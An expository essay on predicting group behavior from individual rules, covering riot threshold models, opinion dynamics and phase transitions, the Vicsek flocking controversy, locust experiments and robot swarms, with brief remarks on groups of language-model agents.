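# Predicting the group behavior of many AI agents from their individual rules

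## What it means to predict a group from its members

Predicting a group's behavior from that of its members is an old problem in sociology and in statistical physics, which derives the properties of bulk matter from the motions of its particles. Social scientists call it the micro-to-macro problem. The goal is to predict what many agents will do together from an *individual rule*, the probabilities with which one agent acts, given what it perceives and remembers. The agents may be people, locusts, robots or trading programs. In much recent work they are *language-model agents*, programs that use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to choose their actions.

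### A riot of one hundred and a riot of one

The best-known illustration of the difficulty comes from sociology. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square. Each has a *threshold*, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins, because everyone else needs at least two others to be rioting already.

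The two crowds differ in only one of their 100 people, and the average threshold is 49.5 in the large riot and 49.51 in the small one. Granovetter remarked that a newspaper would still blame the large riot on a crowd of radicals and the small one on a lone troublemaker among solid citizens.

Let F(x) be the share of the crowd with thresholds at or below x, and r(t) the share rioting at step t. Then r(t+1) = F[r(t)], and the riot stops growing where F(r) = r. An observer who knows every threshold can easily work out whether there will be 100 rioters or one, but knowing only the average threshold is not enough.

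An observer usually knows something in between. Granovetter also supposed that each crowd is a random draw of 100 people from a large city where all the thresholds from 0 to 99 percent are equally common. The chance that a crowd contains nobody with threshold 0 is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37 percent, and in that case nobody riots. In a further 14 percent of crowds, exactly one person has threshold 0 and nobody has threshold 1, so only one person riots. About half of the crowds from this city therefore end with at most one rioter, and the rest have more. The right prediction here is a distribution of outcomes, which one night's events can hardly confirm or refute.

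A prediction can also be a *bound*, meaning a limit that the group will not pass or a result that it is certain to reach. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the condition for a riot that everybody joins. For every number L from 0 up to one less than the size of the crowd, more than L people must have thresholds of L or lower. The riot stalls at the smallest L for which this fails, which in Granovetter's altered crowd is 1. The same reasoning works with much less information. If no more than five people have thresholds of five or lower, the riot will never exceed five people, whatever the exact thresholds of the others. This bound doesn't predict what happens below the limit, but it may be more useful to somebody responsible for safety than a good guess at the exact number.

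Much of the fragility in the example comes from the unnatural exactness of Granovetter's people. A person with a threshold of 2 never joins one rioter and always joins two. Macy and Evtushenko replaced this step with a smooth curve, on which a person becomes steadily more likely to join as the riot approaches the threshold, and they also let people leave. At one of their settings, somebody with a threshold of 2 joins a riot of one with a probability of about 45 percent in each round, so the gap that stopped the altered crowd soon closes. Making individuals less predictable in this way removed most of the crowd's unpredictability, and the effects of the noise grew with the size of the group. But because people may now join early, a riot can start where exact thresholds would have ruled it out, and the bound of five no longer holds with certainty. Language-model agents are closer to these noisy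 people than to Granovetter's exact ones, since their answers to the same prompt often vary.

### Order, noise and sudden change

Physicists describe such outcomes with terms they developed for magnets. In the Ising model, the textbook model of a magnet, each atom points up or down and tends to align with its neighbors, while heat disturbs the alignment. Below a critical temperature, one direction prevails throughout the material, but above it neither does. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto, 2007) treats the Ising model as a very simple model of opinion, with people in place of atoms.

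An *order parameter* is a single number that measures how ordered the whole group is, such as the net magnetization, the size of the majority or the number of rioters. A *control parameter* is a quantity whose change moves the group from one regime to another, such as temperature, noise, density or group size. A *phase transition* is a qualitative change in the group's state at a critical value of a control parameter.

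A small calculation shows how a transition follows from an individual rule. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Opinion dynamics*, write the rules of the standard opinion models as formulas for the rate at which an agent takes up an opinion, given how many of its contacts hold it. In the voter model the rate is simply the share of contacts who hold the opinion. Under the majority rule with noise, an agent adopts the majority view among its contacts with probability 1 − Q and the minority view with probability Q. Suppose that each agent consults three others, drawn at random, and that a share x of the population says yes. The chance that at least two of the three say yes is 3x² − 2x³. The population is therefore steady when

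x = Q + (1 − 2Q)(3x² − 2x³).

An even split always solves this equation. The other solutions satisfy d² = 3 − 2/(1 − 2Q), where d is the majority's lead, ranging from 0 at an even split to 1 when everybody agrees. They exist only when the noise Q is below 1/6. The lead is tiny just below that value and grows to 38 percentage points at Q = 0.15, 71 at Q = 0.1, and 100 without noise. This is a *continuous transition*, in which the order parameter (here d) grows smoothly from zero once the control parameter (here Q) passes its critical value.

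The calculation used the population average in place of the three particular agents that each agent consulted. This substitution is called *mean-field theory*. It greatly simplifies the problem, since 100 agents with two opinions have 2 to the power of 100 possible configurations and mean-field theory tracks a single number. But Starnini and colleagues note that it neglects correlations between the agents' states. This does little harm in a large group where everybody interacts with everybody, but it can cause large errors where people attend mainly to their friends. In Granovetter's example, a person with a threshold of 50 percent is in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 are rioting. If 15 of this person's 20 friends are among the rioters, and each friend counts double, the person perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and joins. Granovetter's group also simulated friendships in the original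 crowd, where everyone riots if friendships are ignored. For most settings, the most common result was a single rioter.

*Susceptibility* measures how strongly the order parameter responds to a small push, or how strongly it fluctuates when left alone. Suppose an outside influence shifts the lead toward yes by one percentage point in every round. Agents that ignore each other (Q = 1/2) end up with a lead of one point. At Q = 0.2 the group has no majority of its own, but the same push produces a lead of nearly ten points because agents pass it on to one another. For very small pushes, the amplification grows without limit as Q falls toward 1/6, which is why susceptibility is of interest as a warning signal.

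Other transitions are abrupt. Granovetter also gave the crowd thresholds that follow a bell curve with a mean of 25, then widened the curve while holding the mean fixed. As the standard deviation increases, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. This is a *discontinuous transition*, in which the order parameter jumps from one value to another. The value 12.2 is a *tipping point*, the value of a control parameter at which the group moves to another state. Researchers also use the term for the share of committed agents, those who never change their choice, that is enough to bring the rest to the same choice.

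Discontinuous transitions usually come with *hysteresis*, meaning that reversing the change in conditions does not take the group back through the same states. Granovetter's bell-curve crowd shows hysteresis if people can leave the riot as well as join it. When the standard deviation of thresholds is 10, a calm crowd stays calm. If it rises to 13, almost everybody riots. If it then falls back to 10, the riot continues, because each person now sees about 99 others rioting, which is far above nearly anyone's threshold. Two groups with identical members under identical conditions can therefore be in opposite states because their histories differ. *In search for the social hysteresis* (2020) treats the tipping point and hysteresis as the two signatures of a discontinuous transition, and cites empirical social studies that found both.

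Seemingly minor details of the individual rule can determine whether a group changes gradually or abruptly. In one much-studied model, an agent consults a panel of others and follows them if they all agree, but with some probability ignores them and acts independently. According to *Phase transitions in the q-voter model with noise on a duplex clique* (2015), the transition is continuous for panels of up to five and discontinuous for larger ones. Knowing how often agents deviate from the panel on average may not be enough to predict the type of transition. *When heterogeneity drives hysteresis* (2025) compares populations in which every agent is occasionally contrary with populations in which a fixed set of agents is always contrary. With more than two opinions to choose from, occasional contrariness gives a continuous transition, while permanent contrarians give a jump with hysteresis. When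 agents act independently instead of contrarily, permanent differences between them have the opposite effect and smooth or remove the jump.

These critical values strictly apply only to infinitely large groups. Castellano and colleagues stress that truly singular behavior can arise only in that limit, and that social groups are far smaller than the collections of atoms for which physicists built the theory. A *finite-size effect* is any difference between a real group and the infinite-group theory. The simplest is that chance blurs the line between order and disorder. If 100 agents choose between two options by tossing coins, one option will lead by about eight votes on average, so a lead of that size is not evidence of order. Among 10,000 agents, the average lead is about 80 votes, or less than one percent. Other finite-size effects are more serious. The review *Finite size effects in the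 dynamics of opinion formation* collects models, including Axelrod's well-known model of how cultures form, in which finite groups show apparent transitions and the infinite-group limit leaves out essential behavior.

### How anyone comes to know the rule

Although group behavior can be sensitive to individual rules, a rough version of those rules may be good enough to predict it. Castellano and colleagues describe *universality* in physics, where many large-scale properties depend only on broad features, such as symmetries and the number of dimensions, and not on microscopic details. Similarly, Sumpter, Mann and Perna (2012), in *The modelling cycle for collective animal behaviour*, note that rush-hour congestion depends strongly on the density of cars and hardly at all on where the drivers are going. How rough a rule can be depends on the question and on how close the group is to a transition,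 and it also matters where the rule came from.

Sometimes the individual rule is fully known because a designer wrote it, as in simulated flocks and robot swarms, whose programs anyone with access can read. Knowing the rule does not by itself reveal what the group will do. *Indirect Swarm Control* (2023) found that small differences in the interaction rules or the surroundings led to fundamentally different group states. Its goal was to map which settings, including the number of robots, produce a desired behavior such as circling, so that nobody would need to run a new simulation each time.

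For animals, and mostly for people, researchers have to infer the rule from watching the group. Universality makes this harder, because if many rules produce the same pattern, the pattern cannot reveal the rule. Sumpter and colleagues filmed glass prawns for six minutes in a ring-shaped arena 20 centimeters across. The prawns went from moving in both directions to moving mostly in one, and several quite different models reproduced this accurately. To tell the models apart, the researchers had to calculate how probable each one made every observed change of direction by individual prawns. The best-scoring model assumed that prawns react to others much farther away than they can plausibly sense. Among the models that did well, only those that gave the prawns a memory of earlier encounters allowed a believable short range. Granovetter had warned on similar grounds that it is "hazardous to infer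 individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". A rule fitted to a group's behavior will also reproduce that behavior, so a fair test needs a different group. Sumpter and colleagues compared their fitted models with larger groups of prawns for this reason.

The third route is to measure the rule by questioning one agent on its own. With people this rarely works outside small experiments, and people may behave differently in a laboratory than elsewhere. Language-model agents are much easier subjects, as *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) explains. A researcher describes a situation in a prompt, sends it as often as necessary, counts the answers, then changes one detail and starts again. The researcher can use the resulting probabilities to fit a *surrogate*, a statistical model that stands in for the agent and takes little computation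 to run. An agent that receives the same prompt behaves the same in a group as it did alone, so the measurement applies to the group, but only if it covered everything the agent responds to. Memory of past encounters, an assigned personality, the choice of language model and the number of contacts can all shift the answers, so leaving any of them out can cause errors.

Such predictions are also needed in practice. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warned that developers test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact with each other. Groups of advanced agents were still rare then, but some already traded million-dollar assets. Hammond and colleagues list phase transitions among the dangers. In a phase transition, a small outside change, such as the arrival of new agents, abruptly shifts the behavior of the whole system. They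 also acknowledge that most research on such instabilities concerned small, abstract games between simple learning programs. In 2026 Baumann and Starnini cited social media platforms populated by AI agents and cybersecurity incidents caused by swarms of them. The same year Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London, described experiments in which populations of the same language model, doing the same task, reached opposite outcomes only because they differed in size.

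## Flocking particles and marching locusts

Group size is also central to a long dispute about the Vicsek model, a simulated flock in which anybody can read the rule each particle follows. Physicists use the model as the simplest example of collective motion. Biologists later used it to explain how locusts march, although locusts have no written rule to read and the evidence for their rule came from watching groups.

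### The Vicsek model

In 1995, Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, scattered point-like particles over a square box and gave each a random heading. All of them move at the same constant speed v. At every step, each particle works out the average heading of all the particles within a radius r, itself included, and turns to it with a random error. In symbols, particle i updates its heading θ and its position x by

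θᵢ(t+1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ + Δθ

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + vᵢ(t).

The angle brackets stand for the average over the circle of radius r, and Δθ is a random angle between −η/2 and η/2. The noise η is the main control parameter. At η = 0 the particles follow their neighbors exactly, and at η = 2π their headings are completely random. Another control parameter is the density ρ, the number of particles per unit area. A particle that leaves the box on one side re-enters on the opposite side.

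Three particles within reach of one another might have headings of 350°, 10° and 60°. The ordinary average of these numbers, 140°, is useless because 350° and 10° are only 20° apart, on either side of 0°. The model instead adds the headings as arrows of equal length and takes the direction of the sum, here about 19°. If η is 1 radian (57°), each particle then has its own error of up to 29° in either direction. Errors of −20°, +5° and +25° would give new headings of 359°, 24° and 44°.

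The order parameter is the length of the particles' mean velocity, divided by their speed:

vₐ = |v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N| / (N v).

The score equals 1 when all N particles move the same way. For the three particles above, it is 0.87 before the step and 0.95 after it. For four particles heading north, east, south and west, it is 0. Their average heading is undefined, so the rule has a gap. *Comment on "Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles"* points this out, and one of its suggested repairs is for the particle to keep its old heading. Exact cancellation is rare, though, because chance gives a disordered group a small lead in some direction, as it did with the coin-tossing agents. The average score of a disordered group is about 0.14 for 40 particles and 0.009 for 10,000.

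Vicsek's group took r as the unit of length and set the speed to 0.03, so a particle needs 33 steps to travel the radius of its own circle. They simulated groups of 40 to 10,000 particles at a density of 4, which gives each particle about a dozen neighbors, and gradually lowered the noise η. Below a critical noise η_c, the particles began to move together in a random direction, and the order grew smoothly from zero, roughly as (η_c − η) to the power of 0.45. This is close to the square-root growth of the majority in the three-contact opinion model described earlier. Raising the density at fixed noise had a similar effect.

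Vicsek and colleagues concluded that the transition is continuous. The smooth curve fitted the data over a wider range as the groups grew, and they wrote that "only an extremely unusual crossover could change this tendency". They also reported that varying the speed between 0.003 and 0.3 did not affect the results.

### Gradual change or jump

Nine years later, Grégoire and Chaté reached the opposite conclusion in *Onset of collective and cohesive motion*. They first tried to measure the exponents more precisely by using better statistics, but obtained only a roughly consistent set. They then changed where the error enters the rule. In Vicsek's model, each particle calculates its neighbors' average heading exactly, and the error is added when it turns. In the altered version, the error is in the particle's estimate of its neighbors' headings, because a random vector is added to their sum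 before the particle takes its direction.

The alteration makes the effect of the noise depend on how closely the neighboring particles agree in direction. Suppose a circle contains five particles and the random arrow is 2.5 units long. If all five particles agree, their arrows add up to 5 units, and the random arrow can deflect the result by at most 30°. If their arrows nearly cancel out and add up to only 1 unit, the random arrow can send the particle in any direction. Under Vicsek's original rule, the maximum error is the same in both cases. The altered version jumped between order and disorder in a box 32 units wide with about 2,000 particles, while the original still changed smoothly at that size.

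Grégoire and Chaté then simulated the original rule in much larger boxes, up to 1,024 units wide, and found a jump there too. Near the critical noise, the order parameter's distribution had two peaks, so the flock was usually either clearly ordered or clearly disordered. *Collective motion of self-propelled particles interacting without cohesion* (Chaté, Ginelli and colleagues, 2007) shows a large flock switching abruptly between the two states at constant noise. The large simulations also showed hysteresis. The ordered particles gathered in dense bands that traveled steadily through a thin, disordered background.

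The bands help explain why the jump did not appear in small systems. A particle in a crowded spot averages over more neighbors and so follows the common direction more reliably, so dense regions become ordered first. But a band and a disordered background can coexist only in a box with room for both. At a density of 2 and a speed of 0.5, according to Chaté and colleagues, the jump appears only in boxes at least about 128 units wide, which hold some 33,000 particles. This was roughly the largest size in the early studies by Vicsek's group. Large flocks also change slowly. In one box 512 units wide, the order parameter near the transition stayed correlated with its earlier value for about 100,000 steps, so a short run could easily have shown only one of the two states.

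Vicsek's group replied in *New aspects of the continuous phase transition in the scalar noise model*, arguing that the jump disappears at low speeds. Aldana, Larralde and Vázquez (2009), in *On the emergence of collective order in swarming systems*, reviewed both sides and added simulations at the original speed of 0.03, where the change still looked smooth with 131,044 particles. They argued that slow steps are realistic for birds, which can see much farther than they fly between course corrections. They also suspected that the jump at higher speeds was an artifact of the simulated box, in which particles that leave on one side return on the other. They judged that none of the many techniques physicists had tried was conclusive. The model has several parameters, and a result found in one range of their values may not hold in another.

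Aldana and colleagues also explained why the type of transition could matter to an animal. When a predator attacks, a school of fish splits and regroups as a whole. One hypothesis is that the fish adjust their behavior to bring the school close to a transition. Near a continuous transition, the distance over which fish influence one another grows without limit, so the entire school can respond to what a few fish see. Near a discontinuous transition, this distance typically stays finite, so a joint response would be much harder.

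Most physicists now agree with Grégoire and Chaté that the transition is discontinuous. *Exact results for active particle models* (2025) reports this without qualification, and *Multi-Particle Collision Framework for Active Polar Fluids* (2025) describes a weak jump, with bands and background coexisting only in a narrow range of conditions. The review *Interplay of sync and swarm* (2025), however, limits the jump to very large systems and high speeds. *Unifying Interpretations of Phase Transitions in the Vicsek Model* (Yu, Li and Xu, 2025) calls the transition discontinuous when noise drives it and continuous when the average distance between particles does.

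New simulations do not necessarily settle which type of transition occurs. *Generalized particle systems* (2026) reproduced the transition with 256, 1,024 and 4,096 particles and found that it sharpened as the number of particles grew, but could not identify its type. Very large simulations have also revealed other states, including a "cross-sea" pattern of crossing bands, which *Active-learning mapping of the Vicsek model phase diagram* (2026) lists among the recent discoveries.

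The rule takes two lines to write down, but after three decades specialists still disagree about the conditions under which the answer holds. The 1995 simulations were probably accurate for 10,000 slow particles. The mistake was extrapolating to groups of any size, which seemed safe because the data showed a clear trend. Someone who tests a few thousand artificial agents and sees gradual change could make the same mistake about a larger population with the same rule.

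### What symmetry can predict

The physicists John Toner and Yuhai Tu published a theory of flocks in 1995 that does not depend on the details of any individual rule. In *How birds fly together*, they treated the flock as a fluid, with a density and an average velocity at each point, and asked which equations such a fluid could obey. Symmetry narrows the choice considerably. If no direction is special, then turning the whole flock by some angle must turn its entire future by the same angle. For a flock with the same velocity v everywhere, the simplest rate of change that meets this condition is

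a v − b |v|² v,

where a and b are numbers and b is positive. Symmetry forbids a constant push, for example, because a push would favor one direction. If a is negative, any common motion dies away. If a is positive, the flock settles at a speed of √(a/b), in a direction that chance selects. The full equations add terms for differences between one place and another, including one for the way a moving flock carries its own pattern of velocities along.

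From these equations, Toner and Tu derived that a flock on a flat surface can keep a common direction over any distance, even though each member responds only to those nearby. This surprised physicists because the Mermin–Wagner theorem rules out such order in two dimensions for arrows at fixed positions that align with their neighbors in the presence of heat. In that case, small deviations add up until distant regions point in unrelated directions. The theorem does not apply to flocks because they are not in equilibrium. A particle that deviates also drifts sideways and meets new neighbors, which spreads information about direction faster than it could pass between fixed positions. Their longer paper, *Flocks, herds, and schools*, describes a negative feedback in which the deviations speed up the transport that suppresses them.

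The theory can't predict the critical noise for a particular rule. In the simplified equation, the critical point is where *a* passes through zero, but symmetry does not determine how *a* depends on noise, density, speed or the radius of the circle. Researchers have to measure this dependence or calculate it from the individual rule. Grégoire and Chaté therefore called the equation phenomenological, meaning that its form is chosen to suit the phenomenon rather than derived from the particles. They noted that its interesting predictions concern flocks that are already ordered. Some of these predictions are still unsettled. In 2025, *Comment on “The inconvenient truth about flocks” by Chen et al*, by Chaté and Solon, and *Response to the comment on The inconvenient truth about flocks*, by Chen, Jentsch and colleagues including Toner, disagreed about how fluctuations in flat flocks grow with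 distance.

Such coefficients can be calculated from an individual rule, but only with an approximation. *Hydrodynamics of perceptual matter* (Salahshour, 2026) derives fluid equations for animals that turn toward or away from the neighbors they see, and traces each coefficient to how sharp the animals' senses are and how they choose a direction. The derivation treats any two animals that meet as statistically independent, so it leaves out the same kind of correlations as mean-field theory, but it gives thresholds and distances that cannot be derived from symmetry alone. In these calculations, two populations become unstable at the same threshold but begin to form patterns with different spacings.

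Because the symmetry argument uses so little information, its conclusions can hold even if we are mistaken about the individual rule. Such a mistake can make predictions of critical values wrong, however, and the history of locust research shows how easily it can happen.

### From the ring arena to virtual reality

Young desert locusts cannot fly, but they march in bands that can devastate crops. Buhl, Sumpter and colleagues (2006), in *From disorder to order in marching locusts*, put different numbers of them in a ring-shaped arena and tracked which way they walked. Sparse groups moved in both directions, while dense groups marched together one way around the ring. The researchers reported a rapid transition at a critical density, as the Vicsek model predicts, and a version of that model fitted to the ring reproduced the pattern. The study became a standard example of a physical theory that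 works for animals.

The design had a weakness that is hard to avoid with real groups. In an arena of fixed size, density rises with the number of animals, and *How many more is different?* (2025) notes that the effects of group size and density are then difficult to separate. Order also tends to rise with density, so a locust in a crowded ring has more neighbors and those neighbors agree more with each other. We therefore cannot tell from its behavior whether it responds to the number of neighbors or to their agreement. Under the Vicsek rule, the number should matter even at the same level of agreement, because averaging over more neighbors cancels out more of their individual errors.

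*The behavioral mechanisms governing collective motion in swarming locusts* (Sayin, Couzin-Fuchs and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the individual mechanism. Its senior author, Iain Couzin, had also worked on the 2006 study. The team began in Kenya in February 2020, during the largest East African outbreak in years. They removed the antennae of 89 locusts to remove their sense of smell, painted over the parts of the eyes that detect polarized light in 54, blinded 114 completely, and handled another 110 without harming their senses. They then returned all of them to a marching band. The blinded locusts kept moving, but in random directions, even where neighbors constantly bumped into them. The others marched with the band, so locusts evidently coordinate by sight.

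The team therefore manipulated vision, in a laboratory in Konstanz. A single real locust walked freely on a device that kept it in place, surrounded by a three-dimensional projection of 64 virtual locusts. In a real group, as Couzin explained in the Max Planck Society's *Rewriting the rules of locust swarms*, each animal both influences the others and is influenced by them, which makes the mechanism hard to infer. The virtual swarm avoided this problem because the researchers controlled it. They varied its density from 1 to 64 locusts per square meter and, independently, its order from 0 (random headings) to 1 (all headings the same). Sayin and colleagues report that the earlier ring experiments had covered 2 to 62 moving locusts per square meter.

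Over 421 trials, the real locusts aligned more closely with the swarm when it was more ordered, but density made no significant difference. Locusts followed even a very sparse swarm if its members were moving in the same direction. The team then reanalyzed the 2006 data, which Buhl had helped to provide, accounting for the statistical effects of comparing groups of different sizes. Alignment did not depend on density in these data either.

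Another experiment tested the Vicsek rule against its main rival. The researchers placed each of 50 locusts midway between two virtual bands marching in the same direction, with each band either 8 or 50 centimeters away. A locust that aligns with its neighbors should march parallel to the bands, even if it is also attracted to them, because the pulls from left and right cancel out. Most of the locusts instead walked directly toward one band or the other.

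The team also tested whether locusts march because of a reflex that makes many animals turn with a moving pattern in their field of view. Locusts raised alone turned with moving dots slightly more strongly than locusts raised with others. But in a coherent virtual swarm, only the locusts raised with others marched along. The reflex is therefore unlikely to explain the marching.

Sayin and colleagues proposed a different individual rule, based on a *ring attractor*, a circuit whose neurons represent directions around the animal. Each visible neighbor excites the neurons for its *bearing*, the direction in which it lies. Nearby excitations reinforce each other and distant ones compete, until one peak of activity remains and sets the locust's course. The circuit does not represent which way neighbors are heading. The model predicted that a locust behind two others would walk between them when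 they were close together and choose one of them when they were far apart, and 11 locusts in virtual reality did so. Simulated groups of such agents also became highly ordered, because a locust that keeps walking toward neighbors that are moving away ends up going the same way as they do.

Physicists who study the Vicsek model did not accept that the results refuted it. In Physics Magazine's *Desert Locusts Follow Unexpected Motion Rules*, Alexandre Solon said that "nobody would expect the Vicsek model to describe such situations accurately". He said the model captures universal properties of collective motion, while one locust facing complex stimuli needs a more detailed description. Suraj Shankar agreed about the model's purpose but thought the findings called for a revision of simple flocking models. Couzin said of the earlier findings, "Things we thought we saw weren't there." The physicists'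 defense works well against the experiment with two bands, but it is less convincing against the new analysis of the ring data, since a density-driven transition in a group is exactly what the Vicsek model is supposed to predict.

The choice between the two rules matters in practice. If the Vicsek rule were correct, thinning out a band to below the critical density should stop it from marching together. According to Physics Magazine, the ring-attractor model allows coordinated motion even at low densities, so thinning could fail. But the new model produces order only under certain conditions. In *Allocentric flocking*, Salahshour and Couzin (2025) studied groups in which each animal perceives only the bearings of the others. The whole group became ordered only if the animals represented those bearings relative to something fixed in the outside world, such as a landmark, and not just relative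 to their own bodies.

### Several rules for one pattern

A model with the wrong individual rule can thus fit a group well, which is also a reason for caution about magnet models fitted to groups of language models. The glass prawns described earlier posed the same problem, and so do mosquitoes. *The complex swarming dynamics of malaria mosquitoes* reproduced realistic swarms with simulated insects that hardly interact. Each one is attracted to a visual marker on the ground and aligns its flight with the direction of the sunset. An observer who assumed that the insects were responding to one another could have fitted rules of attraction and alignment to the same swarm.

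Alignment may still be a real rule in other species. *Closed-loop real-virtual interactions validate 3D model of social coordination in fish* reports experiments with live fish and virtual partners that support a model combining alignment with attraction. Earlier tracking of fish also found separate alignment and attraction components in how they turn.

But even a measured tendency to align does not prove that the animal follows an alignment rule. In *Bearing, heading and the perceptual geometry of collective motion*, Salahshour (2026) considered an animal that responds only to its neighbor's position and perceives that position slightly late. The animal steers toward where the neighbor was a moment ago, which turns it a little against the neighbor's motion. The delay also makes a neighbor moving away seem closer than it is. If attraction weakens with distance, a departing neighbor therefore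 attracts the animal more strongly than an approaching one. Turning toward a departing neighbor means turning in its direction of travel. For one simple form of attraction, the theory predicts that the animal will seem to avoid its neighbor's heading at short range and match it at long range, switching at a distance of 2 units. In simulated pairs, the switch came at 1.95 units.

Salahshour also derived a way to tell the two explanations apart. A delay affects the response to changes in both a neighbor's distance and its bearing, and the way attraction falls off with distance fixes the ratio between the two effects. A true alignment rule has an independent strength, so it need not produce that ratio. Such tests are hard to apply to real animals, because in a well-ordered group a neighbor's position and heading often predict the same turn, while in a disordered group there is little coordinated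 turning to explain. In recordings of schooling fish, neighbors' headings helped explain turning when it was measured one way but not another, and in walking pigeons the data were inconclusive.

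## Robot swarms whose group behavior was derived from the program

Engineers who build robot swarms write the rule each robot follows. Some first decide what the group should do, then look for a rule that provably produces that behavior.

### Particles that gather

Cannon, Daymude and colleagues (2016), in *A Markov Chain Algorithm for Compression in Self-Organizing Particle Systems*, looked for a rule that would make very simple particles gather into a compact clump. No particle leads the others or senses anything beyond its immediate neighbors. The particles occupy points of a triangular lattice, a grid in which every point has six neighbors, and they start as one connected group. At each step, chance picks a particle and one of the six points around it. If that point is empty, the particle compares k, the number of neighbors it has now, with k′, the number it would have there. It then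 moves with probability

min(1, λ^(k′ − k)).

When the control parameter, called the *bias parameter* λ, is greater than 1, particles are more likely to make moves that gain neighbors than moves that lose them. At λ = 4, for example, a particle always accepts a move that takes it from two neighbors to four, but accepts the reverse move with probability 1/16. The rule also forbids any move that would split the group or open a hole in it, and a particle can check for both by examining the points around it.

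Cannon's group chose these probabilities so they could calculate how often the system visits each arrangement in the long run. An arrangement's probability is proportional to λ raised to the number of neighboring pairs. In a connected group of n particles without holes, that number is 3n − p − 3, where p is the length of the perimeter, so the probability is also proportional to λ^(−p). Each particle counts only its own neighbors, but every arrangement becomes more likely than any with a longer perimeter.

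This alone does not make the group compact, because far more arrangements are spread out than compact. Three particles have 11 possible arrangements: two triangles, with three neighboring pairs each, and nine chains, with two pairs each. The chance of finding a triangle is therefore 2λ/(2λ + 9), which is 18 percent when neighbors make no difference (λ = 1), 31 percent at λ = 2 and 47 percent at λ = 4. At λ = 4, each triangle is four times as likely as each chain, but the nine chains together are still more likely than the two triangles.

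In large groups, the number of arrangements with perimeter p grows at most roughly as (2 + √2)^p, while the probability of each one falls as λ^(−p). If λ is greater than 2 + √2, or about 3.41, the probability falls faster than the number of arrangements grows, so long perimeters become rare. Cannon and colleagues proved that for each such λ, the perimeter stays below some constant multiple of the shortest possible one, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially with the square root of n.

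They proved the opposite for λ below 2.17, where the perimeter is almost always at least a fixed fraction of the longest possible one. Particles can therefore be clearly biased toward having neighbors and still remain spread out. This half of the proof needed a lower bound on the number of arrangements, which came from an earlier computer count of benzenoid hydrocarbons, molecules whose hexagonal rings form the same patterns as the particles. That count had found about 2.4 × 10³³ possible patterns of 50 rings. There is no proof either way for λ between 2.17 and 3.41, but Cannon and colleagues conjecture that a phase transition occurs at a single critical value in this range.

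The guarantee is weak for small groups. At λ = 4, the theorem can only limit the perimeter to about 8.8 times the minimum. The perimeter of 100 particles ranges from 32 to 198, so this limit rules out nothing. Guaranteeing less than twice the minimum requires λ above 11.7 and a "sufficiently large" group, and no one knows how large that is. The rule worked much better in simulation. A line of 100 particles gathered within 5 million steps at λ = 4, but had not gathered after 20 million at λ = 2.

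The theorem also describes only the group's long-run behavior and sets no limit on how long the group may take to reach it. In simulations, doubling the number of particles multiplied the steps needed by about ten. A very high λ strengthens the guarantee but makes the gathering much slower.

### Magnetic robots without a computer

Li, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Programming active cohesive granular matter with mechanically induced phase changes*, tested the theory on robots that cannot count, communicate or compute. These robots cannot follow the 2016 rule, which requires each particle to know how many neighbors it would have after a move and never to break away from the group. The team, which included all four people who wrote the 2016 paper, therefore changed the rule. Under the new rule, a particle moves to an empty adjacent point with probability λ^(−k), where k is its current number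 of neighbors, so a particle with more neighbors is less likely to move.

The long-run probabilities keep the same form because they depend only on how likely each move is compared with its reverse. Here that ratio is λ^(−k)/λ^(−k′) = λ^(k′ − k), as before. But particles can now separate, so the team needed a new theorem, which guarantees gathering when λ is above 5.66 and dispersal when λ is between 0.98 and 1.02. The simpler rule leaves a much wider gap, from 1.02 to 5.66, in which nothing is proved.

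In the robots, magnets take the place of the calculation. Each robot is a cylinder 6 centimeters wide that weighs 60 grams and stands on two dog-toothbrush heads, as Li and colleagues describe. A vibrating motor drives it around in rough circles. Loose magnets in its rim turn so that any two robots attract each other, and a robot held by several neighbors has more trouble breaking free. Magnet strength replaces λ as the control parameter, and the main order parameter is the number of robots in the largest cluster.

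The researchers scattered 30 robots in an arena, with a gentle airflow to keep them off the walls. Robots with weak magnets (a pull of 5 gram-force, the weight of 5 grams) stayed dispersed, while robots with strong magnets (19 gram-force) clumped together. As the magnets got stronger, the largest cluster grew abruptly and then leveled off. Detailed physics simulations of the robots, with 150 runs at each of 35 magnet strengths, produced a similar pattern.

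As with the locusts, a similar curve is only weak evidence for the theory. A stricter comparison requires knowing which value of λ corresponds to each magnet strength. Li and colleagues obtained these values from the simulations by counting how often a robot gained or lost neighbors while completing half a circle, and λ rose exponentially with magnet strength. With these values, the lattice model closely matched the share of simulated robots in the largest cluster. The match is convincing because λ came from the movements of individual robots, not from the cluster sizes it was used to predict. However, those robots were moving inside a simulated group, so this was not a prediction from one robot on its own.

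The theory was less accurate about the shape of the clumps. It predicts that the perimeter of a large clump grows as the square root of its size, a power of 0.5. In simulations of 400 strongly attracted robots, the power was 0.66 ± 0.07. Without walls it was 0.59, but with an uncertainty of 0.18. The location of the transition is also unclear. Li and colleagues related their model to a standard equation for mixtures that separate. From this they estimated a critical λ of about 1.33 for an infinite system and concluded that the transition should be continuous. But in their simulations of the lattice rule, 400 particles stayed dispersed at λ = 1.5.

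The real robots don't meet all of the proof's assumptions. They move through continuous space, their speeds and magnets vary, and their paths are mostly circular instead of random. The proof still holds if the probability of leaving k neighbors differs from λ^(−k) by no more than constant factors. But it also requires that the system, once settled, makes every move as often as its reverse, and robots that keep circling in one direction violate this condition. The evidence that the theorem's conclusions apply to these robots comes from experiments.

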